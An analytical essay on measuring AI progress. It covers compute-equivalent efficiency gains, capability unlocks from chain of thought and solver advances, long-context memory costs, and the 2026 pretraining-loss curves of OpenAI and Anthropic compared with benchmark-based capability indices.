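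In chip-hours, the reduction was about 220-fold, from 5,376 to 24. The price of a chip-hour also fell, from $8 to $3. But an H100 does much more work in an hour than a TPU v3, so even the 220-fold reduction is partly a hardware gain. Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data without dividing the gain among them. Byrnes offers a tentative split:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
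|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation from better hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Hardware tuning | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The hardware factor comes from an Epoch AI estimate that chips perform 30% more operations per dollar each year. The other factors are informed guesses that bring the product to 600. On these figures, software progress was 40-fold (5 × 8), or about 70% a year. Algorithmic progress in the strict sense was only fivefold, or about 26% a year.

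Later results from the project suggest that data plays a large role. The leaderboard of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) records the time needed to beat GPT-2 on the same eight-chip machine. Two rounds of changes in February 2026, including a switch to eight-bit numbers and larger training batches, each saved about 5%. In March, a change of dataset cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

Patel and Han's experiment is a partial check on Byrnes's split, since their largest runs used about a quarter as much compute as the first nanochat record. Their separate gains of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models multiply to 44, close to Byrnes's 40. However, changing both together gave a measured gain of only about 15. If that figure also held for nanochat, hardware and tuning would have to explain a factor of 40 instead of 15. The two projects use different benchmarks, and nanochat includes newer methods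 such as the Muon optimizer, so its software gain may be larger. Training nanochat's current design on GPT-2's data would directly measure the contribution of data.

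## When a new method makes a task possible for the first time

A new method has a compute-equivalent gain only if the older method could have matched it with enough extra compute. Some new methods matter because they can do a task that the older method could not. Calling such a method a "capability unlock" can mean any of three different claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What the old method would need | Compute-equivalent gain | Example |
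|---|---|---|---|
| Strict unlock | No finite amount of compute is enough | Undefined | A model that can use only the last ten tokens can't answer a question about the previous page |
| Practical unlock | More compute than anyone could obtain | Finite, but only extrapolation can estimate it | Matching the new method would occupy all the world's chips for a million years |
| Change of kind | An input, output or tool that it lacks | No common scale exists | A text-only model can't take a photograph as input |

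### How the gain behaves near a ceiling

An invented example shows how the efficiency measure breaks down. Suppose that two methods have these error rates on a test:

Old method: error = 30% + 70% × (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.1)

New method: error = 5% + 70% × (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.1)

More compute reduces both errors by the same amount, but the old method's error can never fall to 30% and the new method's can never fall to 5%. Solving each equation for C at a target error T and dividing the results gives the gain:

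G = ((T − 5%) / (T − 30%))^10

| Target error | Compute for the old method | Compute for the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 430 |
| 50% | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²¹ | 3,300 |
| 40% | 2.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10⁵ |
| 31% | 2.8 × 10³⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 25% | No amount is enough | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | Undefined |

To reach 40%, the old method needs a run about 56 times as large as the largest known one, which developers might manage within a few years. To reach 31%, it would need a billion chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, to run for about nine million years, so the new method is a practical unlock at that target. At 25% the new method is a strict unlock, even though it needs less compute than today's largest runs use. Both methods are the same in every row of the table, so the gain varies only because the target does. This is an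 extreme case of the threshold dependence that researchers found in image recognition.

In practice, nobody knows the old method's floor exactly. Suppose that researchers have tested the old method only between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The following curve has a floor of 20% instead of 30%, but it stays within one percentage point of the original over that whole range:

error = 20% + 80% × (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.081)

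On this curve, the old method reaches 25% with about 7 × 10³⁴ FLOP, so the new method is a practical unlock rather than a strict one, with an efficiency gain of roughly 2.6 billion times. No one could run the old method at that scale to test which of the two curves is right. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, who couldn't obtain that much compute anyway.

### The argument from missing tasks

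Capability unlocks are the basis of an argument that efficiency figures understate progress:

1. Some methods have a ceiling on what they can do.
2. Some new methods raise that ceiling.
3. Comparisons that use only the tasks both methods can do leave these cases out.
4. Efficiency figures therefore understate progress.

The first two premises are about what methods can do, and the evidence for them comes from mathematics and from old software that still runs. The third is about how researchers make comparisons. The conclusion also requires a way to decide how much a newly possible task should count.

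### A ceiling that follows from a method's design

A proof about a method's design is better evidence of a limit on what the method can do than a fitted curve is. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares what a transformer can compute when it answers immediately with what it can compute when it first writes intermediate tokens. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it computes an immediate answer in the same number of sequential steps however long the input is. Some tasks seem to need more steps as the input grows.

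Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and the task is to give their final order after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person would update the order after each instruction. A transformer that answers immediately has to process the whole list in a fixed number of stages. With a chain of thought, it can write down the new order after each instruction, which makes each step easy.

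Merrill and Sabharwal's results depend on how the number of intermediate steps grows with the input length n:

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every task that a finite-state machine can do, including the cups |
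| Polynomial in n (up to a fixed power of n) | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof that more steps give more power shows how to simulate a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each intermediate token carries out one step of the machine's computation. The tape would not fit inside the network, so the token records the symbol the machine writes and the move it makes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) summarises how the transformer reads the tape back. It adds up the past moves to find the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote then.

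The cups are a strict unlock only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists widely believe this, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey lists even the question of whether TC⁰ equals P as open. Because P contains NC¹, a proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ would have answered that question. *The Lagrangian Brain* (November 2026) still states its result about transformers with the condition "unless TC⁰ = NC¹".

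Recent AI-written proofs have not removed the condition. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Trusted assumptions can also turn out to be false. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, from which researchers had derived many other results about the difficulty of problems, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The cups result rests on a different hypothesis, but the refutation is a reason to keep the condition in mind.

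One version of the result needs no unproved assumption. If a transformer stores its numbers with a constant number of bits, then without intermediate steps it can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class known to be smaller than TC⁰. The problem of rearranging five cups lies outside AC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a constant-precision transformer can solve it if the number of intermediate steps grows in proportion to the length of the list. Chain of thought therefore makes an otherwise impossible task possible for this idealised model. Theorists more often let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, because a constant-precision transformer can't spread its attention evenly over a long input.

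Both versions require a single fixed model to be correct on lists of every length. Real lists have a maximum length, and a developer who scales up the old method can add layers. One or a few layers could combine the instructions in pairs, the next could combine the pairs into fours, and so on, so about 20 rounds would cover a million instructions. With any limit on length, the cups are no longer a strict unlock, and they may not be a practical one either if training could find this solution. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the hardest problems in P, so those are more likely to remain unlocks in practice.

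The theorems also concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. In an experiment in *The Lagrangian Brain*, transformers with two and six layers were trained to combine permutations of five elements, the cups task. They were exactly right on at most 14.4% of sequences of length 40, even though training had included sequences of that length. The theorem can't explain this failure, because it sets no limit at a fixed length. On simpler versions of the task, an LSTM remained exactly right on sequences longer than those in training, while the transformers were right on at most 0.3% of them. A trained model may therefore perform far below its theoretical limit, and a gain in practice is not evidence that the limit has changed.

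Intermediate steps also use inference compute. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably intractable in practice. A problem in P that takes n³ steps would need 10¹⁵ tokens for an input of 100,000 tokens. A chain of thought makes such a problem solvable in theory, but the compute it requires still limits what a model can solve in practice.

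### The objection from brute-force sampling

A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability above zero. Any finite answer therefore has some chance of appearing, and someone who can check answers could sample from an older model until it produces a correct one. By this argument, no task with a checkable answer is strictly impossible for the older model.

If the probability of a correct answer is p, the expected number of attempts is 1/p. Suppose that only one answer of 1,000 tokens is correct:

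| Average probability of each correct token | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 23,000 |
| 0.9 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.5 | 10³⁰¹ |

If the old model's geometric mean probability per token is 0.99, repeated sampling is practical and the model arguably had the capability all along, whereas at 0.9 sampling is hopeless. A small change in accuracy at each step can therefore reduce the attempts needed from an impractical number to some thousands, so a task can become practical for the first time without any deep change in method.

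The objection is correct about single answers, unless software excludes unlikely tokens. But a program that picks tokens at random would also write every correct answer eventually, so by this standard every method has every capability. Sampling also requires a reliable checker, which exists for formal proofs but not for most essays or business plans. And it uses inference compute, so it does not supply the missing figure for training compute. The objection does not affect the theorems about transformers, which require one model to give the right answer every time.

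In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow imagines that someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking every group of 300 would eventually settle the question, but a network of one billion users contains more than 10²⁰⁸⁵ such groups. Nobody knows a significantly faster method in general. A method fast enough to make the search practical would be very valuable, even though the task was always possible in principle.

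A theoretical advance can also fail to make any new task practical. The algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis decides whether a logical formula has a solution, and for very large formulas it is far faster than trying every possibility. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it runs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. A faster algorithm therefore makes new tasks practical only if its advantage begins at input sizes that people can use.

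### Problems that old solvers could not finish

The best measurements of tasks becoming practical for the first time come from outside machine learning, from mathematical programming solvers. This software finds the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. In linear programming, the quantities can be any numbers and all the relationships are linear. Problems are much harder in mixed-integer programming, where some quantities, such as the number of trucks, have to be whole numbers.

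Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer, which separates software improvements from hardware improvements. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. They found that hardware had become about 20 times faster for this work.

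| | Linear | Mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the comparison | 60 | 339 |
| Solved by both old and new within 24 hours | 56 | 105 |
| Average speed-up from software on those problems | about 9 | about 50 |

For linear programming, the speed-up captures most of the progress. With enough time and memory, the old solvers finished all the test problems that the new ones could solve. For mixed-integer programming, the factor of 50 covers fewer than a third of the problems. The old solvers could not solve 149 of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark collection within a day. The new solvers solved those 149 in a geometric mean of 104 seconds, and finished 123 of them in less than ten minutes. Koch and colleagues conclude that their speed-up factors considerably underestimate algorithmic progress.

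They refuse to combine the two results into one number. Studies often enter the time limit as the running time of a problem that a solver fails to finish, sometimes multiplied by a penalty. On MIPLIB 2017, this procedure can produce almost any factor:

| Time entered for an unsolved problem | Factor with a one-hour limit | Factor with a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| Ten times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
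| A hundred times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The solvers are the same in every cell of the table. Dividing the one-day time limit by 104 seconds gives another estimate of the speed-up, about 830. This is a valid lower bound on the average speed-up for the 149 problems, but Koch and colleagues consider it misleading as an estimate because a longer limit would have given a higher bound. They recommend reporting the factor of 50 for the problems both generations can solve, and separately reporting that only the new solvers can solve 62% of the problems.

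Few of these problems are likely to be strict unlocks, because the old solvers search systematically and would usually finish with unlimited time, memory and numerical precision. A day is also a modest limit on running time. The evidence for a practical unlock is that extra time helped little. The old solvers took between two and 24 hours on only 14 problems, and they solved most of what they could solve in a day within the first two hours. Koch and colleagues say that massive computing power has solved only a few individual problems. They conclude that faster computation alone does little to extend the range of problems people can solve, and that better algorithms are needed.

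An older comparison that they summarise shows the same pattern. Between 1991 and 2007, the share of 1,852 mixed-integer problems that the solver CPLEX could finish within 30,000 seconds rose from 15% to 67% on the same hardware. The average speed-up of about 68-fold does not show that the number of solvable problems more than quadrupled.

A speed-up factor applies only after a problem has been solved once, as the very large linear problem zib03 shows. When researchers published it in January 2008, no solver could handle it, partly because it needed about 256 gigabytes of memory. The first solution, in April 2009, took 139 days. About ten years later, modern software on a newer computer took 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues describe the first year as "infinite progress" and the next ten as a 200-fold speed-up. They see the same sequence in mixed-integer programming, where better algorithms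 nearly always account for the step from unsolvable to solved. Algorithms and hardware then both cut the solving time until the problem counts as easy, and after that most of the improvement comes from hardware.

The new solvers improved more on some problems than on others. Most of the new techniques exploit a special structure in certain problems or fix a weakness on one class of them, and each added technique helps a smaller share of problems than the last. Five problems from a 2003 collection were still unsolved. The second premise is therefore well supported for particular kinds of problem, but the limit on what can be solved does not rise for every kind at once.

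### Long documents and the limit of memory

Some algorithmic advances have made it practical for language models to take in longer texts at once. Steven Byrnes gives these "unlockers of long context windows" a separate category in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length it would need so much memory that the chips would be idle almost all the time.

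The demand comes from the keys and values, two lists of numbers that each attention head stores for every token so that later tokens can refer back to it. For a model of roughly GPT-3's dimensions, with 96 layers, 96 heads per layer, 128 numbers in each list and two bytes per number, the memory needed per token is:

2 × 96 × 96 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 megabytes

The keys and values for a 128,000-token document would take up about 600 gigabytes, more than seven times the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip, before counting the model's weights. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. This cuts the memory needed by a factor of 96, to about 6 gigabytes.

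Counting training FLOP misses this gain and can even show a loss. Byrnes notes that multi-query attention performed worse than the original design at the same context length. Its compute-equivalent gain on short texts would therefore be below one, even though it made models usable on long documents. Later designs, grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention, recovered most of the lost performance and kept memory demand low.

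Long contexts also need suitable training. A method called YaRN adapts a model trained mostly on short texts to longer ones, and it needs little further training because it starts from a good approximation. According to a commenter on Byrnes's essay, YaRN extended one recent model's context from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 2,000 training steps.

This does not strictly make the task possible for the first time, because a developer with enough chips could spread the stored keys and values across them, though inefficiently. Byrnes considers the category very important but can't quantify it, and doubts that it could contribute more than a factor of 100. The breakdown of gains up to 2023 by Gundlach and colleagues leaves out long-context methods, so it can't be used to estimate their contribution.

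### What AI studies do with the missing tasks

The third premise holds for some estimates of algorithmic progress but not others. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which leaves out every higher level of accuracy. MIRI tracks each capability threshold from the point when a model first reaches it. If that model got there because of an unlock, the measured fall in compute includes only the later savings, not the unlock. The 200-fold speed-up on zib03 also leaves out the first solution.

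Studies that fit a curve to many models count newly possible capabilities as ordinary efficiency gains. The preferred scaling law of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues has no irreducible loss, so it implies that any method can reach any loss above zero with enough compute. The straight capability lines in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* have no ceiling either. If an old method does have a ceiling, the efficiency gain on tasks above it is infinite, but these studies report a finite one. They may also overstate the gain on familiar tasks, because a new skill that raises a model's overall score counts as a compute saving on every task.

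A 50-fold speed-up on problems that both old and new solvers can solve is accurate for those problems. It understates overall progress only if the newly solvable problems it excludes matter, which is a separate judgement. The size of the understatement depends on how many of those problems are in the test and how much each one is worth. Koch and colleagues point out that the choice of problems biases the result in both directions. Difficult problems are more likely to enter a collection, which favours new solvers, and developers have tuned recent solvers to the MIPLIB collections. But people tend to formulate problems that current solvers can handle, so the collections contain too few problems that nobody can solve yet.

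AI benchmarks have similar biases. If researchers design a test around what the latest models can do, it will contain many tasks that older models fail, and unlocks will look common. The argument's conclusion is therefore sound as a warning that gains on shared tasks are only part of the progress. It does not justify multiplying the published yearly rates by a correction factor, because there is no neutral count of the missing tasks.

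### Can post-training count as efficiency?

Byrnes also has a category for changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), long reasoning before an answer, multimodality (handling images or sound as well as text), and tools. Byrnes considers them all important but separate from the claims of exponential efficiency gains.

A commenter disagreed about most of the list. Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and reinforcement learning with automatic checks have all raised benchmark scores, so a much smaller model trained with these methods can match a larger base model. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a compute-equivalent gain like any other. Davidson and colleagues used the same reasoning for tools when they compared Toolformer with GPT-3.

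But the commenter also argued that reinforcement learning made advanced mathematics, programming and the independent use of tools possible, and that these had been far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both claims can be true only if they are about different tasks. If a larger base model would eventually reach the same score on a task, the ratio exists and Byrnes's category is too broad; otherwise, there is no ratio and Byrnes is right. The same technique can improve efficiency on a multiple-choice test and make a research problem solvable for the first time, so researchers have to settle the dispute by comparing models task by task rather than by categorizing techniques.

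The efficiency measure works least well for multimodality. Researchers could give a text-only model a written description of each photograph and compare its score with a multimodal model's, but the result would depend on who wrote the descriptions. If a description already mentions the crack in a bridge, the text-only model no longer has to find it. The two models can therefore be compared only on the part of the task that remains after someone has described the image.

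Byrnes replied mainly about which published rates these changes could explain. The historical halving time of eight months covers only pretraining. Dario Amodei's fourfold rate comes from a passage about "shifting the curve", and the commenter acknowledged that Amodei discusses reinforcement learning separately, under the heading "shifting the paradigm". So neither rate was meant to include the gains from reasoning. The commenter concluded that researchers should now compare compute with benchmark scores, even though that comparison also includes the effect of better data. In reinforcement learning, the effects of the data and the training method are hard to separate anyway, because the practice tasks are useless without the method.

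### A paradigm shift on two scales

A change in method can also look very large on one scale and small on another, even if no task was impossible before. For example, a new paradigm might gain as much capability from each doubling of compute as today's paradigm gains from a thousandfold increase. If today's paradigm gains 10 points from every tenfold increase in compute, a thousandfold increase adds 30 points. The new paradigm would gain those 30 points from each doubling, or about 100 points from every tenfold increase.

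Now suppose that better algorithms within the new paradigm raise its score by 100 points with no extra compute. Each paradigm gives a different size for the improvement:

Old paradigm as the reference: 10^(100/10) = 10¹⁰

New paradigm as the reference: 10^(100/100) = 10

The improvement is equivalent to a ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute on the old scale, but to no more than a tenfold larger training run on the new one. The old paradigm would take about eight and a half years to make the same progress if training compute grew fivefold a year and software improved threefold a year.

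One objection to this thought experiment, which comes from a discussion among forecasters, was that massive progress without much growth in effective compute is a contradiction, because effective compute has to rise when capability does. But the size of the rise depends on the reference method. The rise looks small only when the new paradigm is the reference. It is vast when the old paradigm is the reference, and infinite if the old paradigm could not reach the new score with any amount of compute.

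Either scale is correct on its own, but a forecast that combines them will be wrong. A forecaster might take the tenfold gain from the new paradigm and look up the effect of a tenfold increase in compute on the old paradigm's curve. They would forecast a rise of 10 points, when the actual rise is 100.

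## Prediction loss and capability indices as measures of progress

The size of a compute-equivalent gain depends on the choice of reference method. Pretraining loss and capability indices need no reference method because they measure how well each model performs without identifying what made it better. In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster than before, while benchmark-based capability indices kept rising at about their earlier rate.

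### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out text from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI had released, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, and the unreleased model gave it 48%.

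Pachocki argues that loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and does not saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they could use it as an early warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. The main evidence is that new abilities have followed falls in loss. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

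The match between loss and mathematics is informative, but OpenAI noticed it only afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The models that produced the mathematics had also gone through post-training, so the base model's loss can't fully explain the mathematics.

### The break in February 2026

In their analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a four- to tenfold speedup, so the acceleration is more certain than its size.

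Steady growth in compute would not produce such a bend, because under a scaling law loss falls by less each year as it approaches its floor. Either compute began to grow much faster, or the methods, the data or the measurement changed.

AI may have sped up the research. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that many people attribute a recent acceleration at Anthropic to coding agents that help develop new models. Such agents could also have helped OpenAI reduce its loss. But the published series doesn't show how OpenAI made its improvements, and Pachocki says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

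A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI caught up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the bend coincides with a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. That leaves time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and then do several overlapping runs with compute it couldn't use well before. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

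The bend could also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same text with fewer tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 90, spread over 100 tokens, for an average of 0.90. If a new tokenizer covers the passage with 95 tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the average rises to about 0.95. An uncorrected switch of this size would hide as much improvement as METR's fit finds in two years of the earlier period, making the early trend too flat and the bend too sharp. It would not cause the fall in 2026, which would require another switch, to a tokenizer that uses more tokens for the same text.

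The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using little held-out text. Random error from a small sample is a poor explanation for a fall in loss across several models, because every model was tested on the same text. A more serious limitation is that all of the text is code from one company. Raschka gives adjusting the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. Raising this share could lower a model's loss more on a codebase than on ordinary prose.

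### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study, published the company's own series in a reply to Pachocki. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and three successive Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, Fable 5.2 later reached 0.237, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November.

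Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then at a rate of about 0.043 a year over the next seven months, to the unreleased model. The pace roughly doubled, although part of the increase comes from ending the series with a model that has had no delay before release. METR's updated analysis also found that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

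The levels in the two series can't be compared because each company uses its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A loss of 0.225 therefore doesn't make Anthropic's model three times as good as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.732. Units alone can make a difference this large. If tokens average four characters, a loss of 0.90 per token is the same as 0.225 per character. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would remove the effect of the tokenizer, but some text would still be easier to predict. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every company's models.

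OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. Both pairs cover about the same period, from mid-2024 to late 2026. Comparing percentage changes removes the effect of a fixed difference in units, but not the effect of measuring loss on different text. If OpenAI had stalled and then caught up, its total improvement should be close to that of a company that had improved more steadily. This rough comparison therefore favours the delayed-scaling explanation.

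### What loss leaves out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan objects to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based on loss, and the objections also apply to using loss to measure progress.

The main one is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks:

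| Model | Pretraining loss, on the company's own scale | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

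GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, yet scores 12 points lower. A low loss therefore suggests a minimum level of capability but not a maximum. This is because a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's loss, as Pachocki's post acknowledges. The two companies' scores are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

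Kaplan also objects that developers could easily inflate their models' loss to stay within a limit. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, add other training objectives, or leave the test text in a format unfamiliar to the model. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a developer that wanted a worse score on a capability index would have to sell a worse model or lie about the result. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be highly capable, but its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite.

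No such limit exists yet, so developers have had little reason to make their past figures look worse. But they could also make some of the same changes for honest reasons. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once because this works better, and the model's next-token loss would then no longer fairly summarize what it had learned.

### Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

A capability index measures finished models, including the effects of post-training. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with rescaled units. Ho and colleagues developed that method because each benchmark is useful for only a short time. Weak models all score near zero and strong models all score near 100%, so a benchmark can only distinguish models that score between those extremes.

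The method gives every model a capability K and every benchmark a difficulty H and a slope s, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark from these three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (K − H)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise from there. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, while one that mixes easy and hard questions has a gentle one. The method estimates a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 3, their predicted scores would be:

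| Model | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.2% | 23% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 99.8% | 57% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.96% | 88% | 1.7% |

Only the middle benchmark separates the models clearly. The method compares models that are much further apart by using overlapping benchmark results. If an old model and a middling one have scores on the same easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one have scores on the same hard benchmark, the middling model links the other two, even though they have no useful test in common. The scale can continue upwards after each benchmark saturates, as long as researchers keep releasing new benchmarks and some models are tested on both old and new ones.

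Ho and colleagues fitted the formula's capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these provide too little overlap. Although the fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, the capability of the best models rose along a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

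A single number can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate because nearly every model scores close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates it. They add that the index inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including the possibility that developers have trained models to do well on them.

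### The size of a point

The units of the index are partly a convention. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fix the units by setting one benchmark, WinoGrande, to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

A deeper problem is that equal steps on the scale are equal only because of the formula. Let U = exp(K) be a new measure of capability and V = exp(H) a new measure of difficulty. The formula then becomes:

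score = Uˢ / (Uˢ + Vˢ)

This predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, so test results can't be used to choose between the two scales. But progress looks different on each. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and then to GPT-5, K rises by 0.49 and then 0.56, which looks steady, while U rises by 3.1 and then 6.1, which looks like an acceleration. Linear growth of 0.55 units a year in K is equivalent to exponential growth of 73% a year in U.

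Compute-equivalent gains don't have this problem, because relabeling capability levels doesn't change how much compute each model took to reach its level. The choice of scale still matters when researchers assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, since a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

METR's time horizon uses a plainer unit, human working time. Ho and colleagues found that it rises with the index (R² = 0.85), and that one unit of capability corresponds to a roughly 40-fold longer horizon. But multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always increase the difficulty for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore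 much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

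### Why loss broke trend and the indices did not

METR found no break in early 2026 in the ECI or in its own Capability Index (MCI), which it used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A lack of sensitivity doesn't easily explain this, because Ho and colleagues' method detected a simulated doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. If progress on benchmarks had sped up as much as progress on loss, the change should have been visible well before November.

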